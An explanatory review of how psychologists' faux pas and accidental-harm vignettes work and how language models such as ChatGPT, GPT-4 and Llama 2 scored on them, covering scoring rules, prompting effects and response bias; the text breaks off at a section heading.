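# How language models perform on tests of intentionality attribution and faux pas recognition

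## What do faux pas and accidental-harm tests measure?

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, believe, want and intend, and to use that understanding to explain or predict what they do. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone standing by a closed window who hears a friend remark that the room is hot, and understands the remark as a polite request to open the window. Psychologists have used the term since 1978, and many of their tests are vignettes, short written stories followed by questions. Since 2023, researchers have given the same stories to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

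A faux pas test describes a hurtful remark and checks whether the reader recognizes that the speaker did not know it would hurt. An accidental-harm test describes an injury or a death and checks how much the reader's judgment depends on what the person who caused it believed. Both relate to intentionality attribution, which means judging whether a person caused an outcome on purpose.

### Knowing, foreseeing, intending, and failing to think

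Asking whether someone meant to cause harm involves several questions, including whether she expected the harm and whether she wanted it. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) separated these two with versions of a story about Jenny, who has to weld metal in a sculpture class while her partner holds one of the pieces. Jenny either expects the heat to travel along the metal and burn her partner's hand or thinks the weld is safe. She either wants to burn the hand or only wants to join the metal. The versions also differ in whether the hand burns or the partner happens to let go in time.

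Jenny's knowledge is her grasp of the facts, such as that metal carries heat and that her partner is holding it. Her foresight is her expectation that the weld will cause a burn. On the definition Cushman takes as standard in philosophy, she intends the burn only if she both foresees it and wants it. Some philosophers add that the harm must come about by the means the person planned. On their view, if Jenny meant to burn her partner through the metal but dropped the torch on her partner's hand by mistake, the burn would not be intentional. Ordinary speakers do not always follow either definition. They tend to call a foreseen side effect intentional when it is bad and unintentional when it is good, a pattern psychologists call the Knobe effect.

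Negligence is a further case, in which a person did not foresee the harm but should have. *The development of intent-based moral judgment* (Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues, 2013) describes two nannies who each thoughtlessly leave an infant in a locked car on a hot day while they pick up groceries. One car's vents stay open and the child is fine; the other car's vents close automatically and the child dies. Neither nanny wanted to cause harm, but people blame them because neither seems to have thought of the danger.

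Vignettes often don't specify whether the person who caused harm was negligent. Nothing in the welding story indicates whether a student in Jenny's position ought to have known about the heat. Readers can fill that gap with their own assumptions, so some of the blame they give for an "accident" may be for carelessness.

### The story of Jill's curtains

A faux pas is a remark that unintentionally hurts or embarrasses someone because the speaker did not know or had forgotten something. Baron-Cohen, O'Riordan, Stone and colleagues (1999) introduced the faux pas test in *Recognition of Faux Pas by Normally Developing Children and Children with Asperger Syndrome* because they wanted a harder test than the existing ones. Shapira, Zwirn and Goldberg (2023) report in *How Well Do Large Language Models Perform on Faux Pas Tests?* that most clinical tests of theory of mind suit a mental age of four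 to six. The faux pas test is for children of about seven to eleven.

The test booklet, *Faux Pas Recognition Test (Child Version)* (1999), has ten faux pas stories. In one of them Jill has just moved house and has bought new curtains on a shopping trip with her mother. She has barely hung them when her best friend Lisa visits and tells her "those curtains are horrible, I hope you're going to get some new ones." Jill asks whether Lisa likes the rest of the bedroom. The experimenter then puts four questions to the child:

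1. In the story, did someone say something that they should not have said? (Yes.)
2. What did they say that they should not have said? (That the curtains are horrible.)
3. What had Jill just bought? (New curtains. This is the comprehension question, and it catches children who lost track of the story.)
4. Did Lisa know the curtains were new? (No. This is the knowledge question.)

Strachan and colleagues argue that a reader must represent two mental states to get this right: Lisa does not know that she should not say what she says, and Jill feels insulted or hurt by it.

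The story doesn't state what Lisa knew, so a reader has to infer it from her remark. Jill has just chosen the curtains, so an attack on them is an attack on her taste, and best friends do not usually do that on purpose. Lisa also hopes Jill will "get some new ones", so she presumably thinks these are old. Lisa therefore probably did not know they were new. Shapira and colleagues point out that a similar inference in another item depends on assuming good intentions. In that item, Richard says he never liked a toy airplane in front of James, who gave it to him. If Richard meant well, he has probably forgotten where it came from. Without that assumption, he may just be rude, and so may Lisa. The answer key gives "no" for whether Lisa knew, although the story supports only "probably not".

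Each faux pas story has a matching control story in which nobody commits a faux pas. In the control for Jill's story, Michelle has bought a rug, and her friend Samantha comes round and says that Michelle's new rug is just like her own. Nobody has said anything wrong, and Samantha obviously knew the rug was new, since she called it new. The controls are needed because the correct answer to the first question is "yes" in every faux pas story, so a child who says "yes" to everything would do well on that question without understanding the stories. A child with this habit, which psychologists call response bias, would answer the question wrongly for all ten control stories.

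The knowledge question has the same weakness, since its correct answer is "no" in all ten faux pas stories. The answer varies in the control stories. Samantha knew about the rug, but Amy, who comes late to class in another control story, had not heard that a classmate was ill. The control stories can therefore help identify a reader who always assumes ignorance, but only if the researcher uses them and scores their knowledge questions.

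The booklet also contains errors. In one control story, Simon buys Robert a toy car, but the experimenter asks whether Simon knew that *Robert* had given *him* the car. Shapira and colleagues list the expected answer as "yes". A child will probably understand the intended question, but a very literal reader could fairly object that Robert gave Simon nothing.

A child earns one point for a faux pas story only by answering all four questions correctly, and the control stories are scored the same way. Someone with a 90% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, would pass only about 66% of the stories (0.9⁴). A low total also doesn't show which questions the child got wrong. Healthy children aged nine to eleven averaged 8.2 out of 10 on the faux pas stories, with a standard deviation of 1.56, so a typical child fails one or two stories, and a score of 7 is not unusual.

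A larger gap in the design is that the stories include innocent blunders and harmless conversations but no deliberate insults. A reader who took every hurtful remark for an honest mistake would lose no points. Some of the speakers are not especially innocent. In one story, Joe mocks a new boy's looks at the school sinks while the boy is in a cubicle nearby. Joe means the mockery but does not know that the boy can hear him, so the right answer to the knowledge question is still "no". The question measures whether a reader can infer ignorance, but the children's test barely touches the further skill of telling ignorance from malice.

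### The adult version

Stone and Baron-Cohen (1998) loosely based the stories in *Faux Pas Recognition Test (Adult Version)* on those in the children's test, although the adult version has the earlier date. It also has ten faux pas stories and ten controls, but with eight questions for each. The examiner first asks whether anyone said something awkward, then who said it, why it was awkward, why the person said it, whether the person knew the relevant fact, and how the victim felt. Two comprehension questions follow.

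Jill's story changes too. She now gives Lisa a tour of her newly decorated flat and asks for her opinion of the bedroom, and the knowledge question becomes whether Lisa knew who had bought the curtains. That is a slightly different inference, because Lisa could know that the curtains are new without knowing that Jill picked them.

The separate question about why the speaker made the remark comes closest to measuring intentionality attribution. Respondents lose the point if they treat the remark as deliberate. In one story, a diner who has spilled his coffee mistakes another customer for staff and asks him to mop it up. A patient with a brain injury explained this as one man ordering an equal to his knees. Stone notes that, in her experience, even patients with severe brain injuries who miss this question can always say how the victim felt. If that holds generally, seeing that Jill is hurt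 and seeing that Lisa meant no harm are separable abilities, and success at one is poor evidence of the other. It also explains why Stone and Baron-Cohen advise reporting a separate score for each kind of question, not just an overall score. For nearly all of these scores, they exclude any story on which the respondent got a comprehension question wrong.

Their scoring notes allow answers based on negligence. For the curtains story, one accepted reason why Lisa should not have spoken is that one should not criticise a new home without knowing who bought what. This answer faults Lisa for carelessness, and a reader can give it while fully accepting that she did not know.

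Healthy adults also make mistakes on this test. *Social cognition impairment in genetic frontotemporal dementia within the GENFI cohort*, a study of an inherited form of dementia, includes results for 245 healthy controls in eight language versions. They averaged 35.1 out of 40 (standard deviation 4.6), with individual scores from 19 to 40. The researchers set the lower limit of the normal range at 26. Scores fell a little with age, rose with education, and differed between languages, so what counts as "human level" depends on the age, education and language of the people tested.

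### Belief crossed with outcome

A second family of tests compares people who knew with people who did not, a contrast missing from the faux pas stories. In *The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind and moral judgment*, Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007) used two variations of what a character believes and two of what then happens, giving four versions of every story. In one well-known example, Grace puts white powder into a friend's coffee.

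| | The powder is poison and the friend dies | The powder is sugar and the friend is fine |
|---|---|---|
| **Grace believes it is poison** | Intentional harm | Attempted harm |
| **Grace believes it is sugar** | Accidental harm | Harmless act |

Accidental harm is harm caused by someone who neither intended nor expected it, and attempted harm is an act meant to cause harm that causes none. These two cases can distinguish a reader who judges only by the outcome from one who judges only by the person's belief, because the belief and the outcome support opposite verdicts. In the other two cases, where harm is both intended and caused or neither, both readers would reach the same verdict.

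Adults judge accidental harm much less harshly than intentional harm. In *When ignorance is no excuse* (Young and Saxe, 2011), people rated the moral wrongness of a single act from 1 to 7. In stories about poison and a food allergy, intentional harm averaged 6.68 and the same harm done by accident averaged 2.05. People were less lenient about accidental incest, between partners who did not know they were related, which averaged 4.24. A reader who excuses every accident equally therefore doesn't judge quite as people do, though the rule "no intent, little wrong" comes close for physical harm.

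For attempted harm, the answer depends on the wording of the question. Cushman asked some people how wrong the act was and others how much blame the person deserved, using 64 stories built like Jenny's. He then calculated how much of the variation in the average ratings each ingredient explained.

| | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |

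When Jenny tries to burn her partner and fails, people judge the attempt nearly as wrong as a success, but they blame her noticeably less. If she burns her partner by accident, the harm raises ratings of blame more than ratings of wrongness, compared with a case in which she believes her act is harmless and it is.

Courts show a similar split. Cushman imagines two drunk drivers in Massachusetts who lose control on the same icy roads. The one who hits a tree can expect a $250 fine, while the one who hits a girl faces at least two and a half years in prison. Researchers therefore need to compare a model's blame ratings with human blame ratings, because comparing them with human wrongness ratings will make the model look too harsh on accidents.

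Belief also outweighs desire in both rows. In Cushman's example, serving a guest a cake you believe is poisoned is wrong even if you wish the guest no harm, while serving one you merely hope is poisoned, with no reason to think so, is hardly wrong. Grace's story does not separate belief from desire, because it varies what she believes and leaves readers to assume that someone who knowingly serves poison wants the result.

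These ratings partly measure theory of mind. Cushman and colleagues describe research in which people with high-functioning autism judged accidental harm more harshly than a comparison group did, but judged attempted harm about the same. In *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents*, ordinary adolescents rated accidents as less wrong than failed attempts, while adolescents raised in institutions did the reverse and also did worse on tests of theory of mind. Excusing an accident seems to be harder than judging a failed attempt. In brain scans, accidental harm produced more activity than intentional harm in regions that researchers associate with mental conflict, as if people had to hold back a verdict prompted by the bad outcome.

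But the grid leaves out the inference that makes the faux pas test difficult. Cushman's stories state what Jenny thinks, while the reader has to infer Lisa's ignorance. A person or a program could be excellent at weighing stated beliefs and poor at inferring unstated ones. Rating an act as wrong also differs from judging that someone did it on purpose, so in a follow-up Young and Saxe asked separately whether the character knew what they were doing, whether they did it intentionally, and how wrong it was. When a study collects only moral ratings, we have to guess from them whether the respondent judged the act intentional.

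### How children's judgments change

Jean Piaget found that young children think it worse to make a large ink stain by accident than a very small one on purpose. Older children say the opposite. Later research has repeatedly confirmed this shift but found it more gradual than Piaget believed. With carefully built stories, even some three-year-olds take intentions into account, and the blame ratings show that adults still consider outcomes.

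Cushman and colleagues tested children aged four to eight with two stories. In one, Jack throws a ball at the box where it belongs but breaks his mother's mirror. In the other, Cliff throws a ball at the mirror, but misses, and the ball lands in the box. With age, the children relied more on what each boy was trying to do. This change appeared in their answers about who was naughty before it appeared in their answers about punishment.

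Judging accidental harm probably draws on theory of mind. *Priming Children's Use of Intentions in Moral Judgement with Metacognitive Training* describes earlier work in which children who passed a false-belief task were more lenient towards someone who did harm by accident. In a false-belief task, a character puts an object somewhere, someone else moves it while the character is away, and the child has to say where the character will look. The link is only suggestive, because false-belief tasks also require attention and self-control, which improve at the same ages.

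### Prompts, sampling and training

A large language model takes in text, called the prompt, and computes the probability of every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. In these experiments the prompt contains the story, a question and often an instruction, which can matter. Shapira and colleagues, for instance, used the knowledge question both alone and with an instruction to answer "yes" or "no" and to choose the most probable answer if in doubt.

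Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to the computed probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. Temperature is a setting that controls how often less likely tokens are drawn. The model gives each candidate token a score *z*, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model begins its answer about Lisa with "No" 60% of the time and with "It", as in "It is unclear", 40%. At 0.5 the split becomes 69 to 31, and at 2 it becomes 55 to 45. As the temperature approaches zero, the share of answers that begin with "No" approaches 100%.

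One answer at a high temperature is therefore only one random sample of the answers a model might give. Shapira and colleagues took one answer from each model, at temperatures ranging from 0 for OpenAI's GPT-3 on the detection question to 0.9 for an open model called GPT-J. Strachan and colleagues ran Meta's Llama 2 at 0.7 but gave it each test in 15 separate chats, so they could see how much its answers varied.

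A pretrained model is trained only to predict text, using an enormous collection of it. Given the curtains story and a question, it may answer or it may continue with more questions, because either could plausibly come next in a test booklet. A fine-tuned model is a pretrained model that has been trained further to follow instructions and produce answers that people prefer. GPT-J is only pretrained, while ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the chat version of Llama 2 are fine-tuned.

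## How did the first chatbots do on the faux pas test in 2023?

Within months of ChatGPT's release, Shapira and colleagues gave the children's faux pas test to 14 language models. The two best passed 4 of the 10 faux pas stories and ChatGPT passed 3, far below the children's average of 8.2. Strachan and colleagues later cited the study as evidence that GPT models struggle with faux pas. ChatGPT passed 9 of the 10 control stories, far more than any other model, but the way it received the questions gave it an advantage.

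ChatGPT was the only chatbot among the 14 models tested. The others were a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, five sizes of Google's T5, five sizes of Flan-T5 (T5 with further training on instructions), and two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. Each model received a story and a question, with no worked examples. Shapira, a language researcher, and Zwirn, a clinical psychologist trained in diagnosis, judged the answers. One labelled the answers and wrote guidelines, and the other used the guidelines to label them again. They agreed on between 82% and 100% of the labels before discussing and settling their disagreements.

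### Open answers and the ELIZA effect

At first the researchers asked only whether anyone in the story had said something they should not have said, and let the models answer freely. They worried that fluent answers would fool them. People tend to credit a program with understanding because its replies sound intelligent, a tendency known as the ELIZA effect after a 1960s program that imitated a therapist, largely by turning users' statements back into questions. To measure it, Shapira and Zwirn coded each answer on five features:

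- **Correct:** the right answer appears somewhere, even if wrong claims appear beside it.
- **Coherent:** the answer is grammatical, complete and relevant.
- **Persuasive:** it goes beyond "yes" or "no" and offers support, such as true details from the story or a wrong but logical argument.
- **Equivocal:** it hedges towards a wrong answer, with phrases like "difficult to say for sure".
- **Personifying:** it sounds like a person talking, as in "I think".

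ChatGPT answered correctly for 18 of the 20 stories. All 20 answers had each of the other four features, including hedging towards a wrong answer, so even the 18 correct ones hedged this way. The illusion is clearer in the largest T5 model's results. Only 10 of its answers were correct, but 19 were coherent and all 20 were persuasive.

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* that newer models' answers can mislead people because developers train the models to hedge and to offer several possible answers, each with a rationale. A reader who already knows the right answer finds it in the list and concludes that the model got it right.

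Open answers also took a lot of work to score, because experts had to read them all, and some gave no clear final verdict. The researchers therefore switched to short answers for the full test. The chatbots had to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether anyone had said something wrong and about what the speaker knew, give only a quotation for the offending remark, and answer the comprehension question without elaborating.

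When forced to say "yes" or "no", ChatGPT answered correctly for 16 of the 20 stories, compared with 18 under the generous coding of its open answers. Shapira and colleagues attribute many of the seemingly correct responses to over-interpretation by the reader, but for ChatGPT, on this question, the totals differ by only two stories. Hedging isn't always a fault, since some of these stories support only a "probably".

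### Four right answers per story

Across 10 faux pas stories, ChatGPT noticed that someone had said something wrong in 6, identified the remark in 7, answered the comprehension question correctly in all 10, and judged the speaker's knowledge correctly in 7. It passed only 3 stories, because a pass requires all four answers to be correct. If its errors were independent of each other, the expected pass rate would be 0.6 × 0.7 × 1.0 × 0.7 = 0.29, close to the observed 0.30.

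The scoring rule makes the gap between ChatGPT and children look larger than it is on any single question. ChatGPT averaged 75% across the four questions, and about 95% on each would be enough to match the children. A difference of about 20 points per question therefore becomes about 50 points in the final score. ChatGPT misjudged what the speaker knew in 3 stories, not 7, and lost more points by failing to notice the faux pas at all.

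GPT-3 also passed 3 stories. The two larger Flan-T5 models, xl and xxl, passed 4 each, the next size down passed 2, and the largest T5 model passed 1. The other eight models passed none. The xxl model was no better than ChatGPT on any of the four questions and worse at noticing the faux pas. It passed one more story only because its mistakes were concentrated in a few stories, which is a poor reason to rank it higher. Shapira and colleagues say that 20 stories can show whether a model is struggling but are too few to rank models. If we treat the ten faux pas stories as a random sample, 3 passes are consistent with a true pass rate from about 7% to 65%. This range excludes the children's 82% but includes the two leading models' 40%.

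The control stories change the order further. The Flan-T5 model that passed 2 stories had noticed 9 of the 10 faux pas, more than any other model. But it got the same question wrong in all ten control stories, as it would by answering "yes" every time. The largest T5 model did much the same. Over all 20 stories, the number of right answers to this question was:

| Model | Noticed a faux pas (of 10) | Saw that there was none (of 10) | Total (of 20) |
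|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| GPT-3 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Flan-T5-xxl | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Flan-T5-xl | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Flan-T5-large | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| T5-11b | 8 | 0 | 8 |

A program that always gave the same answer would score 10. Flan-T5-xl tied for the best result on the faux pas stories, but it was barely better than such a program at telling whether there was a faux pas.

The stories had been in print since 1999, so the models may have been trained on them. That would normally raise scores, so it probably doesn't explain the low ones. A bigger reason to be cautious about these results today is that the models are old. In *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026), for example, GPT-4 scored 92% on a faux pas test, compared with 95% for neurotypical adults.

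### A question that children skip

ChatGPT passed 9 of the 10 control stories, and the other five models in the table above passed none. Those five scored zero because of one question, "What did they say that they should not have said?" It presupposes that someone said something wrong, but nobody does in a control story. Most models picked a harmless remark from the story or invented one. In the story about Michelle's rug, for instance, a model might quote Samantha's comment that she has one just like it. ChatGPT replied that nothing in the story seemed inappropriate or disrespectful.

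Some models contradicted themselves. In all ten control stories, GPT-3 correctly answered that nobody had said anything wrong, but it never rejected the follow-up question, which implies that someone had. The same inconsistency helped models on the faux pas stories, where that implication is correct. Flan-T5-xl detected a faux pas in only 5 stories but identified the offending remark in 9, so in at least 4 stories it identified the remark after failing to detect a faux pas.

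A child would not face this problem, because under the instructions by Baron-Cohen and colleagues, the experimenter skips the question if the child has said that nobody said anything wrong, and scores control stories on the other three questions alone. The models' prompt also asked for "a quote only", so a model that obeyed could not reply that there was nothing to quote. Under the children's rule, GPT-3 would have passed 7 control stories, Flan-T5-xxl between 6 and 8, and Flan-T5-xl between 1 and 6. Flan-T5-large and T5-11b would still have passed none.

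The way ChatGPT was tested also helps explain its success. When Shapira and colleagues submitted their paper, they could reach ChatGPT only through its website, where a chat keeps the earlier messages. The other models received every question on its own. Once OpenAI gave programmers direct access, the researchers tested ChatGPT again and found that its advantage had come from the message history. When ChatGPT answered "no" to whether anyone had said something wrong, that answer was still in the chat for the next question, and ChatGPT kept its answers consistent. The difference between 9 passes and 0 therefore reflects how the questions were asked as much as it reflects differences between the models.

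The follow-up study in 2024 fits this account. It put one question in each prompt, and the ChatGPT model passed 25% of 44 stories, down from 60% of 20 stories in the original study. Some of the 44 stories were new, so the questioning may not explain the whole drop. Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?* by running the same stories both ways. On 18 of the original children's stories, GPT-4 passed 39% when it received each question separately and 67% when it could also see the earlier questions and its own answers. GPT-3.5 rose from 22% to 39%, while a small Llama 3.1 model stayed at 22%.

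Mousavi and colleagues conclude that asking the questions separately underestimates models, since people treat a story and its four questions as a whole. They also warn against reading the higher scores as better reasoning. That warning seems right for the question of intent, because a model can stay consistent with the "no" it has just given without understanding what Samantha knew about the rug.

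Language models still often accept false presuppositions outside these stories. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested models that write out intermediate steps before answering. The models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false presuppositions about health, science and general knowledge.

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) found in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* that methods which catch more false presuppositions also tend to reject more true ones. When Google's Gemini 3 Flash checked the assumptions behind questions about cancer without outside documents, it rejected 93% of the false ones but accepted only 33% of the true ones. A model that did the same on the faux pas test would do well when asked for the offending remark in a control story, which has none, but badly when a story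 did contain one. The comparison is loose, though, because the cancer questions require medical knowledge, while a control story contains everything the reader needs.

### Writing new faux pas stories

Shapira and colleagues also asked four of the models to write stories. In the prompt, they defined a faux pas, gave two faux pas stories and two control stories from the children's test, and asked for ten new stories of each kind. Each faux pas had to result from something a character did not know or had forgotten. The control stories had to contain conversation that a reader might mistake for a faux pas.

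ChatGPT wrote 20 coherent stories, and 8 of them contained a faux pas. All 8 stated the speaker's ignorance outright. In one, Clair tells guests at a dinner party about a trip and calls a woman she met "the most annoying person I've ever met", "not realizing that the woman was one of the guests". In the story of Jill's curtains, the reader has to infer the speaker's ignorance.

The researchers then asked ChatGPT for the same kind of situation without the explicit statement. It either left the story unchanged or deleted the statement, leaving the reader also unaware that the woman was in the room. A good version has to tell the reader something the speaker doesn't know. For example, the host could greet the woman at the door while Clair is in the kitchen.

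GPT-3 also wrote 20 coherent stories, but none contained a faux pas. In one, Emily says that she can't afford a dress, and Sara tells her not to worry because her parents are rich. Emily is embarrassed because she had forgotten that they were wealthy. The story involves forgetting and embarrassment, but the victim is the one who forgot, and people don't usually forget such a thing. Flan-T5-xxl wrote 12 coherent stories, none of which met the definition of a faux pas story or a control story, and Flan-T5-xl wrote nothing that counted as a story. The control stories from ChatGPT and GPT-3 were too simple to be useful. In the control for Clair's story, for example, she says that the woman was very helpful, which is clearly not an insult.

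These stories are weaker evidence about theory of mind than the test itself, because nobody gave people the same assignment and writing a subtle story is a different skill from understanding one. The prompt may also have encouraged the explicit wording, since the simplest way to show that a character did not know something is to say so. In ChatGPT's 8 stories, the right character was at least the ignorant one, and that ignorance caused the hurtful remark. None of GPT-3's stories did this.

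## Why did GPT-4 fail a test that the weaker Llama 2 passed?

GPT-4 often declined to say whether the speaker in a faux pas story knew the fact that made the remark hurtful. Llama 2 almost always answered that the speaker did not know. That was the correct answer in every faux pas story, so Llama 2 scored close to 100% and GPT-4 scored well below people. Two follow-up experiments by Strachan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 could infer what the speaker probably knew, and that Llama 2's score came at least partly from a bias toward answering that the speaker did not know.

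### One reversal in five tests

The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the largest chat version of Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters. The five tests covered faux pas, false beliefs, irony, hints and "strange stories", in which a reader has to explain why a character lies, manipulates someone or misunderstands something. Each model took each test in 15 separate chats. About 50 people took each test, 250 in all, and further experiments brought the total to 1,907 people. The table shows how each model's scores compared with people's.

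| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Both near-perfect | Both near-perfect | Both near-perfect |
| Irony | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Hints | Higher | No clear difference | Lower |
| Strange stories | Higher | No clear difference | Lower |
| Faux pas | Lower | Lower | Higher |

Llama 2, the weakest of the three models overall, got every faux pas story right in 14 of its 15 chats. GPT-3.5 scored close to zero on all but one of the stories. *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* puts GPT-4's score at about 60%, compared with about 90% for people. GPT-4 got a few of the stories right nearly every time and did much worse on others, whereas its scores on the other four tests hardly varied from item to item.

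The comparison with Llama 2 resulted from peer review. The manuscript originally covered only the GPT models, according to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, which contains the referees' reports and the researchers' replies. One referee worried that nobody could replicate results from a closed model that OpenAI kept changing, and asked for an open one. The researchers had collected the GPT models' answers in April 2023 and added Llama 2 that autumn.

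Strachan and colleagues used the ten faux pas stories from the children's test and five new ones, without the control stories. They scored only the knowledge question, giving one point for "no" and none for any other answer. Their scores therefore measure less than those from Shapira and colleagues, who required four correct answers per story.

Strachan and colleagues had a good reason to drop the first question, which asks whether someone said something they should not have said. Several people answered "no" because they did not want to blame a speaker who had merely forgotten something. One participant wrote that the speaker "didn't say anything wrong because he didn't know", which shows that the participant understood the story. In the supplement to their paper, Strachan and colleagues also apply the original four-question rule. People's scores fell and the models' scores barely changed,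 but the order stayed the same. Llama 2 scored about 13 points above people, who scored about 27 points above GPT-4.

Llama 2 may have outscored people partly because the people did not try their hardest. Shapira told IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, that paid online participants do not always perform a task as well as they could. More careful participants would shrink Llama 2's lead, but they would also widen the gap between people and GPT-4, which most needs explaining.

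### Three explanations for "not enough information"

Both GPT models recognised that Jill would feel hurt, and sometimes added details about why. Their mistakes were about what Lisa knew. GPT-4 typically answered that the story doesn't make clear whether Lisa knew the curtains were new.

Only 2 of 349 responses stated that the speaker knew. In their reply to the referees, the researchers call those two the only errors of that kind and describe the rest as noncommittal answers, such as "There is not enough information to tell". The two GPT models gave 450 answers in total (each model answered 15 stories in each of 15 chats), so 349 is probably the number the researchers marked wrong. People almost never gave a noncommittal answer.

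If GPT-4 had answered "yes, Lisa knew", it would have mistaken an innocent blunder for an insult. "It is unclear" is harder to interpret, because a model could give that answer for several reasons. A reader's answer depends both on how likely they think it is that Lisa knew and on how sure they need to be before committing to an answer. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that she did not know will answer "no" if they need to be 80% sure, but "it is unclear" if they need to be 95% sure. Strachan and colleagues considered three hypotheses, which differ in what the model estimates and in how it turns the estimate into an answer.

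The first possible explanation is a failure of inference. The story doesn't say that it is rude to call a friend's new curtains horrible, so a reader has to supply that social norm. A model that cannot use knowledge from outside the story would have no basis for estimating what Lisa knew, so it should be unable to suggest her ignorance even as a plausible explanation.

The researchers named the second hypothesis after Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally attractive bales of hay because it cannot choose. Under this hypothesis, GPT-4 can identify both possibilities, that Lisa knew and that she did not, but weights them about equally. Some answers fit this pattern. In one, a model wrote that the speaker might not have known, or might have known and just been expressing an opinion. If GPT-4 favors neither possibility, then when asked which is more likely, it should offer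 several explanations without favoring any of them.

The third hypothesis, hyperconservatism, is that GPT-4 infers the most likely explanation but doesn't commit to it, like a reader who is 90% sure of an answer but won't give it until they are 95% sure. If so, GPT-4 should answer that the speaker didn't know when asked only whether it is more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know.

### Asking which was more likely

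The first follow-up kept the stories but changed the knowledge question. Instead of asking whether Richard remembered that James had given him the toy aeroplane, the new version asked whether it was more likely that Richard remembered or did not remember. A reader now needs to be only a little more than 50% sure to commit to an answer. If a model gave an uncertain or wrong answer, the researchers asked it for the most likely explanation of the remark and gave half credit if it then answered correctly.

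GPT-4 answered correctly for all 15 stories in all 15 chats and never needed the extra question. GPT-3.5 also improved greatly. It needed the extra question for about 3% of items, and for about 9% it failed to recognise that anyone had said something wrong. The researchers ran this experiment in April and May 2023, right after the original test, so an update to the models is unlikely to explain such a large change.

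This is strong evidence against the Buridan's ass hypothesis, because a model with no preference would not choose the same side 225 times out of 225. It is weaker evidence against a failure of inference. The new question offers ignorance as one of two options, so the model no longer has to generate that possibility itself. The correct answer is also still the same for every story, so a model that always chose "did not know" would get a perfect score without reading any of them.

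The explanations that the models added to their answers don't settle the matter either. In the supplement, the researchers sorted them into types. Full explanations, which were rare, described what would have happened otherwise: if Alice had realised that Emma had not heard the results of the story competition, she would have been more careful not to give them away. Explanations that repeated events from the story were more common, and circular ones were the most common. One circular explanation was that Lisa probably did not know the curtains were new because she made her remark without realising that Jill had just bought them. But nobody had asked the models for reasons, and people can also explain a sound conclusion badly. So the circular explanations don't show that GPT-4 was guessing, but they are not independent evidence that it inferred Lisa's ignorance from her remark.

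### Stories in which the speaker knew

A referee objected to the unchanging answer, and the second follow-up dealt with this by changing what the speaker knew. The researchers wrote six new stories with three endings each. In one, Jeremy has saved for months to buy a bright green sports car and has parked it right outside his office. His colleague Sophie then arrives, and makes one of three remarks:

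1. In the faux pas version, she complains about the ugliest car she has ever seen, which suggests that she does not know it is his.
2. In the neutral version, she mentions that her alarm clock broke that morning, which suggests nothing either way.
3. In the knowledge-implied version, she tells him she'd love to go for a ride after work, which suggests that she does know.

The final question was whether Sophie more likely knew or did not know that the car was Jeremy's. About 900 people each read one version of one story. Each model received each of the 18 versions 15 times, always in a fresh chat, so no answer could depend on an earlier one.

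A reader who uses Sophie's remark should answer "didn't know" more often for the first version than for the second, and "knew" more often for the third than for the second. People, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 all did both. A fixed bias toward answering "didn't know" cannot produce this pattern, which supports the view that GPT-4's perfect score in the first follow-up involved some inference.

The counts of "unsure" answers show where GPT-4 still differed from people:

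| | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Faux pas | 11 of 303 (4%) | 6 of 90 (7%) |
| Neutral | 28 of 303 (9%) | 42 of 90 (47%) |
| Knowledge implied | 0 of 298 (0%) | 17 of 90 (19%) |

GPT-4 was unsure most often about the neutral stories, where being unsure makes the most sense. A broken alarm clock is no evidence of whether Sophie recognises the car, so it is people's confidence that looks odd here. The last row fits the hyperconservatism hypothesis better. None of the people were unsure about those stories, but GPT-4 was unsure almost a fifth of the time, even though it only had to choose the likelier option. Some of the hints are faint, though. In one story Matt looks forward to indulging his sweet tooth on Christmas Day, which could mean that he knows about his sister's gift of sweets or just that he likes Christmas.

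GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 never answered "unsure", even for the neutral stories. In the original test, GPT-3.5 hardly ever gave a definite answer. The wording may explain the change, but the researchers ran this experiment in October and November 2023, and OpenAI may have updated the model since the spring.

### What Llama 2 did with the same stories

Llama 2 answered "didn't know" more often for the faux pas versions than for the neutral ones, but its answers to the neutral and knowledge-implied versions did not clearly differ. It seems to have treated an insult as a sign of ignorance, but not "I'd love to go for a ride" as a sign of knowledge. Strachan and colleagues conclude that Llama 2's superiority on the original test was illusory and may reflect a bias towards attributing ignorance.

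That seems right about the original score, but in the new data Llama 2's answers did vary with the story. The researchers compared the versions with a chi-square test, whose result grows as two sets of answers become less alike. For faux pas against neutral stories, it was 20.2 for Llama 2 and 8.4 for GPT-3.5, with the same number of answers from each. Llama 2 therefore separated those two kinds of story more sharply than GPT-3.5, which passed both comparisons. If Llama 2 answered "didn't know" for every faux pas version, as its earlier score would suggest, a chi-square of 20.2 corresponds to the same answer for roughly 80% of the neutral ones. It would then have leaned strongly towards "didn't know" while still responding somewhat to the story.

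The evidence that Llama 2 missed the hints of knowledge is also fairly weak. The researchers report a Bayes factor of 0.56, which means the data are about 1.8 times as probable if the neutral and knowledge-implied answers do not differ as if they do. Statisticians usually regard a ratio that small as inconclusive. Llama 2 may have had a slight sensitivity to these hints that the experiment, with six stories and 90 answers per version, could not detect.

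### Working out the response bias

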